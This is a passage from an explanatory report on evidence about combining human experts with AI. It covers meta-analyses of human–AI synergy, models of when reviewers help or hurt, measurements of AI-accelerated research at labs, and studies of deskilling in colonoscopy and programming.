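None of these trials had a third group of tasks that AI did alone. They measure human augmentation, but not synergy. Becker and colleagues come closest, with preliminary tests on some of the same projects. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often build the core of what a task required, but usually left out documentation or tests that the project demanded. Four of the five trials also used models that are now well over a year old, and the fifth used tools from late 2025:

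| Trial | Participants | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting, 2023 | Early-career consultants | GPT-4 |
| Product development, 2024 | Experienced company staff | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Law, 2024 | Law students | o1-preview and Vincent |
| Software, early 2025 | Maintainers of large projects | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Software, from August 2025 | Open-source developers | Developers' own choice of late-2025 tools |

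These effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to the effects current models would have, but the reasons skilled and unskilled people respond differently may hold for longer.

### Why the strongest may gain less

A worker who already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most five points. This ceiling can make AI look less useful to experts than it is, but it does not explain the consulting result, because even with GPT-4, scores averaged less than six out of ten.

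Experts also have knowledge that the model lacks. In the METR trial, the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew well. One developer explained that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, which the assistant had no information about. People new to a project also lack this kind of knowledge, so they lose less by relying on the model.

Checking a model's work takes time, and this is a bigger burden for someone who works fast. Patwardhan and colleagues used a formula for trying a model first, in which the worker does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. Suppose a draft takes 45 minutes to produce and review, and half of the drafts are good enough. A beginner who needs 200 minutes to do the task by hand would expect to spend 45 + 0.5 × 200 = 145 minutes, saving 55. An expert who needs 60 minutes would expect to spend 45 +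 0.5 × 60 = 75 minutes, losing 15. The expert would lose more if higher standards led to more rejected drafts, and less if experience made the review quicker.

Finally, the advice may be no better than what the expert would have done anyway. Suppose a person's final answer is a blend of their own work and the AI's. If S is the person's score alone, A the AI's score alone, and w the weight that the person gives to the AI, then

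gain = w × (A − S)

If w is one half and the AI scores 70, a worker who scores 50 gains 10 points and one who scores 80 loses 5. If the AI scores 90, the first worker gains 20 points and the second gains 5. The weaker worker gains more in both cases, but the stronger worker gains only with the better AI. The results for METR's returning developers would fit this pattern, if the apparent change from a slowdown to a speed-up is real. The results for OrthoPilot, the orthopaedic system that outscored every group of doctors, would also fit, because senior experts gained from using it but residents gained more.

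The blend also implies that the best people can do worse with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of law school exams in which students at the bottom gained enormously from AI, while the more skilled students did worse with it.

### Why experts might gain more

The formula assumes that people give AI the same weight whether it is right or wrong. Experts may do better because they can recognise a bad answer. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the expert always recognises a correct answer when either has one, they fail only when both are wrong, 10% of the time, so their accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. A beginner who is right half the time and cannot tell good answers from bad gains nothing from the same AI. On this view, expertise matters less as the AI becomes more reliable.

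The best evidence that high performers gain more from AI comes from small businesses in Kenya. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study by Otis and others in which entrepreneurs there received advice from generative AI. High performers benefited and low performers tended to do worse, so the study found no overall effect. High performers may have been better at judging when general advice such as "lower your prices" applied, although differences in money or opportunity could also explain the result.

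The consulting experiment offers weaker support. On the brand task, where GPT-4's advice was misleading, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, other things being equal. Because this figure combines people with and without AI, it shows that experience helped with a difficult case, but not that it protected people from bad advice.

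One paper reported a much stronger result, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student released in 2024, described more than 1,000 scientists at a company that develops new materials. It claimed that a machine-learning tool nearly doubled the output of the top scientists and did little for the bottom third, because the best scientists could tell which of the tool's suggestions were worth testing. Before MIT's announcement, prominent economists had praised the paper and news organisations had reported it widely.

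The paper is not evidence for either side, and its claim could still be true. Its brief success shows how little other evidence there was. No trial described here selected people for being among the best in their field and then measured how AI affected their work.

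## What pooled experiments say about combining people and AI

In a meta-analysis, researchers collect all the experiments that meet rules they set in advance, convert the results to a common scale and calculate a weighted average. Because a meta-analysis covers many tasks and kinds of people, it can show whether a result holds widely or depends on the setting. Two meta-analyses by the same team, published in 2024 and 2026, measure human augmentation and human-AI synergy. In both, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

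### How to read Hedges' g

One experiment may report the percentage of correct diagnoses and another a mark out of ten. Hedges' g puts both on the same scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages. J is slightly less than one and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With n participants in total across two separate groups, J is about 1 − 3/(4n − 9).

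In the tax example at the start, lawyers averaged 74 with AI and 65 without it. With 20 lawyers in each group and a standard deviation of 18 points, J is 0.98 and g is 0.49. If the standard deviation were 9 points, the same nine-point gain would give a g of 0.98, because the lawyers' scores would vary less.

By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscores 69% of the other group.

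Both meta-analyses give more precise experiments more weight in the average. They use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one experiment to the next. They also account for the dependence between results from the same participants.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI, not language models.

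| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

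The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. One experiment in the collection shows this clearly because it kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the two together. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

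People gained most from AI in experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone. In those experiments, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Very roughly, working with the AI closed a little over half of the gap between people and the AI.

The estimate for creating content comes from just 34 results, and the true effect could be zero, though the estimate was significantly better than the one for choosing between options. The overall loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction.

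### AutoAnalysis

The newer meta-analysis tests whether the pattern holds for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a system in which AI agents do the reviewing and update the results as new papers appear. The process has four steps:

1. An agent follows citations to and from papers already included. By 26 October 2026, this had produced 15,495 records.
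2. Another agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, reads titles and abstracts. It kept 2,403 papers.
3. GPT-6 Astra reads each paper in full, decides whether it qualifies and extracts the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. It included 420 papers with 1,955 results.
4. A statistical model pools the results.

Augmentation was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Almost none of the papers were in the 2024 meta-analysis, so this is close to an independent replication with newer technology. But most experiments still do not test AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether the human improves on the machine. Only 54 of the 451 did, and the synergy figure comes from 171 results in those 54.

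Augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were both greater when people and AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, and online crowd workers gained less than other participants. The team tested many such characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so the synergy result could easily be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

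About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Synergy also looks slightly worse than it is because the baseline is whichever partner scored higher, and luck inflates that score when the two are close. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

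The automated reviewing needs more checking. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A separate Claude Fable 5.1 agent checked another 30 at each stage and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the extracted data, but finding none in a sample of 30 is still compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers.

Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded preprints and anything not in English. Peer review improves quality but takes time, so many of the pooled experiments used models that have since been replaced. Participants in the two meta-analyses range from crowd workers and students to doctors, and neither analysis gives a separate estimate for the best people in a field. The negative average is therefore good evidence about typical people in typical experiments, but weak evidence about how a leading specialist would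 perform with a current model.

### How a good partner can lower a better one's score

A simple model shows why adding a competent person can make a more accurate AI worse. The AI answers first, and the person either accepts its answer or replaces it. Let

- a be the probability that the AI is right;
- p the probability that the person keeps a right answer;
- r the probability that the person repairs a wrong one.

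The pair is right when the person keeps a right answer or repairs a wrong one, so its accuracy is

ap + (1 − a)r

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy, a, only if

(1 − a)r > a(1 − p)

The left side is the share of all cases that the person repairs, and the right side is the share they spoil. For example, an AI might answer 1,000 questions, and a person might spoil 5% of its right answers. If the AI gets 600 right, the person spoils 30 and must repair more than 30 of the 400 wrong answers (7.5%) to improve on the AI alone. If the AI gets 900 right, the person spoils 45 and must repair more than 45 of the 100 wrong answers (45%). The required repair rate rises because the better AI leaves fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil.

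| AI's accuracy | Repairs needed if the person spoils 5% of right answers | Repairs needed if the person spoils 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 15% | 3% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

Above an accuracy of about 95.2%, someone who spoils 5% of right answers lowers the score even if they repair every error.

For simplicity, the model assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, all errors do equal harm, and p and r stay constant as the AI improves. In practice, people may override a better AI less often, which would help the pair, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would hurt it. The conclusion can also reverse if some errors do more harm than others. If the person in the 90% example repaired only 20 of the 100 errors and spoiled 45 right answers, accuracy would fall from 90% to 87.5%. The review would still be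 worthwhile if each repaired error would have done more than 2.25 times as much harm as each new one.

### What people do with right and wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. They asked 240 people with experience buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was correct 75% of the time.

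Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict rejected 32.2% of its right answers and corrected 43.8% of its errors, so they were right 61.8% of the time. At that rejection rate, they would have had to correct 97% of the AI's errors to beat it. Another group also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. They were right 66.9% of the time, mainly because they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They corrected only 35.4% of its errors. None of the participants were professional car dealers. Nobody judged prices without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice helped them.

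For trained professionals, the best data come from Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, who reanalysed seven studies of clinicians. The clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. In five of the seven studies the AI was simulated. The published counts make it possible to calculate p and r:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Right advice kept (p) | Wrong advice repaired (r) | Repairs needed | Together |
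|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 80% | 66% | 81% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 83% | 29% | 40% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 84% | 49% | 82% | 78% |
| Inflamed bowel, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 90% | 39% | 42% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 90% | 63% | 41% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 95% | 42% | 15% | 80% |
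| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 89% | 86% | 39% | 88% |

Synergy was positive only in the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI on their own, which matches the 2024 meta-analysis. Radiologists reading knee scans with AI got the right answer in two thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong, but still scored lower than the AI alone because they rejected a fifth of its right answers. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions corrected far fewer errors but kept nearly all the right answers, and they did better with the AI than either did alone. Clinicians can therefore gain as much by learning when to accept the AI's answer as by learning to catch its mistakes. The unused advice in the NOHARM trial of physicians also suggests this.

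*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. People who reviewed the AI's answers generally outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from accepting its correct advice than they lost from following its bad advice.

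### Combining independent answers

An expert and an AI can each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a formula can then combine the two answers. This method produces synergy more reliably than having the expert decide between the answers, provided that the expert and the AI make different mistakes and their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

For a question with two possible answers, the formula can be as simple as dividing one side's odds by the other's. Suppose the AI chooses A with 60% confidence, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the expert chooses B with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. If both are well calibrated, their errors are independent and neither answer was likelier at the outset, the combined odds favour B by 9/1.5, or 6 to 1. If the AI had been 95% confident, its odds of 19 to 1 would have outweighed the expert's and the formula would have chosen A, so nobody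 has to decide whether to trust the expert or the AI.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) combined people's and image-recognition programs' answers about blurred pictures. The correlation between two people's judgments was about 0.7, as it was between two programs', but between a person's and a program's it was only about 0.4. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes, so a person and a program usually made a better pair than two people or two programs. The advantage disappeared when one partner was much less accurate than the other.

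Weighting answers by confidence also works on tasks that need expert knowledge. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and versions of the language model Llama 2 to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. The models were somewhat more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human to any team of models improved it. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the answers, teams with a human no longer reliably did better.

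In medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups containing both physicians and models beat individual physicians, individual models, and groups made up only of physicians or only of models. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, but an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed.

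These results show that a weaker human can still add something, but they come from old models that left many errors to correct. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models then available because a far superior teammate can make synergy impossible. This seems to have happened in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026). Managers, investors and language models predicted which of 30 new ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model's ranking correlated with the actual result at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the best human. No combination of humans and models beat the best model alone.

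Statistical combination also has practical limits. A formula can choose between two diagnoses, but it cannot average two legal strategies or building designs. And the expert has to do the whole job before seeing the AI's answer, so the method saves no time.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Most experiments give people little chance to learn what the AI is good at. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. A professional who uses the same system every day may learn far more about its weaknesses.

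Only ten of the papers included feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 in those experiments and −0.17 in experiments without feedback. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. A plausible reason is that an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, and people learn to tell good explanations from bad ones only if they find out which answers were wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

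The evidence for feedback is tentative. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Feedback is also much easier to provide in a laboratory than at work. A lawyer may wait years to learn whether a contract clause holds up in court, and will never find out about most clauses.

If using AI well is partly a separate skill, being good at a task may not be enough to use AI well on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI, and the best teams were not the best at using it. Teams of middling ability struck the best balance between ignoring good advice and following bad advice, while one of the strong teams ignored too much good advice. This is only evidence from a quiz, but it is a reason not to assume that top experts will get the most from AI.

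### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the approach worked. AutoAnalysis provides firmer evidence that divided work is correlated with better results, but it doesn't show that dividing the work caused them.

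Dividing the work can help because nobody has to judge a complete answer. For example, on a job with two equally important parts, an expert might score 90% on the first and 60% on the second, while the AI scores 60% and 95%. The expert averages 75% alone and the AI 77.5%, but together they average 92.5% if each does the part they are better at. The accept-or-override model does not apply because the expert does not review the AI's part, and so cannot replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

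Whoever divides the work must know in advance whether the expert or the AI is better at each part, and this changes with each new model. The parts must also be separable, because an expert who has to understand the AI's part to do their own well must again do much of the checking. Once the AI is better at every part, dividing the work no longer improves quality, although it may still save time or money. Thomas Malone, who worked on both meta-analyses, argues in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations should redesign the whole process instead of just giving some existing steps to AI.

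### Chess with a computer partner

Chess has the longest history of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament let people and chess programs enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with several ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computer help, and won the tournament. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs, and concluded that how well the player and computer worked together could matter more than the strength of either.

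The human advantage faded as the programs improved. The best ones are now much stronger than any human player, and a grandmaster who overrules one during an ordinary game usually chooses a worse move. In the model's terms, a came so close to one that people had almost nothing left to repair. Nobody can say exactly when human help stopped mattering, because few recent contests have matched programs alone against programs with human partners. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly all top-level games are draws, so any small human contribution rarely shows in the results.

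*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how the same thing could happen elsewhere. In its model, people count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor who sees a worrying test result and then hears the AI's warning may treat these as two reasons for concern, even though the AI based its warning on the same test. If AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, AI alone eventually does best. How soon this happens depends partly on how much the person knows that the AI does not.

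Chess differs greatly from most professional work because human players and programs can both see the whole board, and the rules never change. A lawyer may know that a client is bluffing, or a doctor may notice that a patient is afraid to answer, when the AI doesn't have that information. Chess is therefore good evidence that an advantage from human help can be temporary, but a poor guide to how long it will last in law or medicine.

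### Designing better trials

A trial of augmentation should have three arms: people alone, AI alone and people with AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that beating unaided people is too easy a test when the AI is more accurate than they are, because people can pass it by copying the AI's answers. In the AI-alone arm, the AI also needs good instructions and the same information as the experts, or the trial will overstate the pair's synergy.

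Researchers should also report results by level of skill, measured on earlier work. A trial of top performers would need about 128 people in each of two separate groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, and few fields have that many leading specialists willing to take part. A crossover trial would need far fewer.

Trials also need to last long enough for people to adapt. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in how people used the system over time. They propose measuring four effects. The example below imagines doctors six months into a trial, where those who have never had AI are right in 70% of cases:

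| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of AI today, against never having had it | 80% − 70% = +10 |
| Habituation | AI throughout, against first use today | 76% − 80% = −4 |
| Global | AI throughout, against never having had it | 76% − 70% = +6 |
| Skilling | AI throughout but removed today, against never having had it | 64% − 70% = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would show a gain of ten points here, although the lasting gain is six. It would also not detect the loss of unaided skill. To separate the effects, some participants should always have AI and some never, while others gain or lose access at different times. Randomising individual tasks, as METR did in its developer trial, makes the effects hard to separate because people's experience with AI can affect how they do the tasks without it.

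The last requirement is to measure outcomes that matter to the people who rely on the work, such as patients' health and rare but serious errors. Trials should also record how much time the expert spent, because if an expert with AI only matches AI alone on every outcome, an employer has paid for that time without getting better work.

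## Workplace records: how far people still steer, and what happens to their unaided skill

Most trials of AI last an hour or a day, which is too short to show how a profession changes when people use AI all the time. Workplace records, such as a company's log of code changes or a hospital's detection rates, can cover thousands of jobs over months or years. They include projects too large for any trial, and mistakes in that work have real consequences.

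However, workplace records usually lack a comparison group. If a firm's output doubles in the year after it adopts AI, the firm may also have hired more people or bought better equipment, and nobody can observe what it would have produced without AI. Employers also decide how much of their records outsiders may see. Both problems are severe in AI research, where the companies with the most informative records also sell the technology.

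### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, unusual access to its internal data. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and figures on computing power and headcount. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, but did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

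METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader who redrew METR's graph suggests that a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times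 as fast as before, also fits the points quite well (dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*).

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

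Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers go faster. The public version contains a benchmark trend that fits either a modest or a large acceleration, and METR's judgment that the redacted evidence supports a large one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the case for acceleration is stronger with the redacted evidence than without it. That is plausible, since METR controlled its own conclusions and openly criticised the redactions, but outsiders cannot check it.

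Anthropic's own statements show why outside access matters. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

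The assessment compares Anthropic staff who have strong AI with many of the same people when they had weaker AI. It has no comparison with unaided researchers, because the staff were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. It also gives little evidence that AI alone is doing the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs of such work.

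### Twelve times faster at a desk, twice as fast overall

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and how it framed its questions. It also cited previous research showing that accurate answers are hard to get. The open-source developers, for example, felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

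Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the speed-up in research labour that it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

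1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double total progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour L and experimental computing power K matter equally, the rate of software improvement is proportional to √(L × K). With K unchanged, improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
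3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required amount of labour keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for October is ten times.

This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but Cotra thinks much higher or lower figures are plausible, so the agreement is only weak confirmation. The result depends on how far labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. A discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, considers a stricter case in which half of the work is not coding and cannot be replaced by more code. Even instant coding would then only double output. Experts can therefore gain a great deal on individual tasks while their organisation gains much less.

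### Who steers at Google and OpenAI

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind and says that humans remain involved as parts of the work become automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

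AI nevertheless writes most of Google's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that human developers review all the AI-written code. This is compatible with the 88% figure, because a developer can tell an agent what to change, reject its first version and approve its second without typing a line of code. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

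The 88% figure combines changes that needed one sentence of guidance with changes that a person mostly wrote, and it counts a routine update the same as a new training method. It also does not show whether an expert had to do the steering. To find out, Google would need to give the same tasks to agents alone, agents with a junior developer and agents with a leading one.

On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so the remark is consistent with people steering nearly everything. It is harder to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration. AI's contribution may have grown since the data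 behind that report, or AI may have become important to the work without speeding up overall progress beyond its usual trend. An interview is also less rigorous evidence than a safety report.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models. OpenAI says that humans are "still central to AI development". By contrast, the best public models succeed half the time on METR's test tasks of up to 27 hours. Tasks inside a company seem to be much harder for agents than test tasks that take people equally long.

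### Automating a whole research project

In June, Epoch AI proposed a way to track automation across the whole job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a database of American occupations and lists more than 60 tasks in AI research, from monitoring training runs to deciding whether to scale up a training method. Its creators rated each task by how much current AI automates it:

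| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional look-ups, ideas or polishing | Work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
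| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale helps explain how Anthropic could progress twice as fast while people still steered the work. If most tasks moved from 2 to 4, researchers could run far more experiments and still approve every one. Only a move to 5 would remove them from the work. But the scale's creators based the ratings on their own impressions, and they acknowledge that future AI systems might do research in ways that don't resemble a list of human tasks.

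Epoch also tested whether agents could complete a whole research project. In InnovationEval, agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. They conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

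TasteVal gave a more favourable result, with Claude Opus 5.5 beating the best of two or three experienced researchers on set problems. The results may differ because researchers can do well on TasteVal by combining and tuning known methods, whereas InnovationEval requires something close to a new one. InnovationEval's human standard is also unusually high. Its technique was chosen after it had already succeeded, and most researchers who set out to invent a method in a few days would probably not match it either. Because the test covers only one technique and had no people working under the same conditions, it shows that agents fell well short of a good paper, but not that they fell short of a typical researcher.

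### Endoscopists before and after AI

If people still have to steer AI, it matters whether they stay good at the work themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, though these systems are image-recognition programs, not language models.

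Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether they used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after it:

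| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and sex.

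The study had no control group of hospitals that never introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures.

The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was also lower than the old rate without AI, although AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas. A heavier workload or healthier patients would explain why the later rates were low both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill, if it lowered detection by about six points and AI raised it by only three. A trial that compared patients with and without AI in those later months would have found a gain of 2.9 points and missed any such loss.

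Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost their ability to recognise adenomas. They may have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and so search less actively when the system is off, in which case a reminder might restore their performance within days. Patients would suffer either way, but the two problems need different remedies. Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing AI at different hospitals on different dates and regularly testing the doctors on recorded colonoscopies without it.

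### Learning to program with an assistant

People can also fail to build a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. All of them were given two short coding tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

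Programmers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill people most need to check AI's code. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it, and this difference could be due to chance. Programmers without the assistant made more errors and may have learned by having to resolve them.

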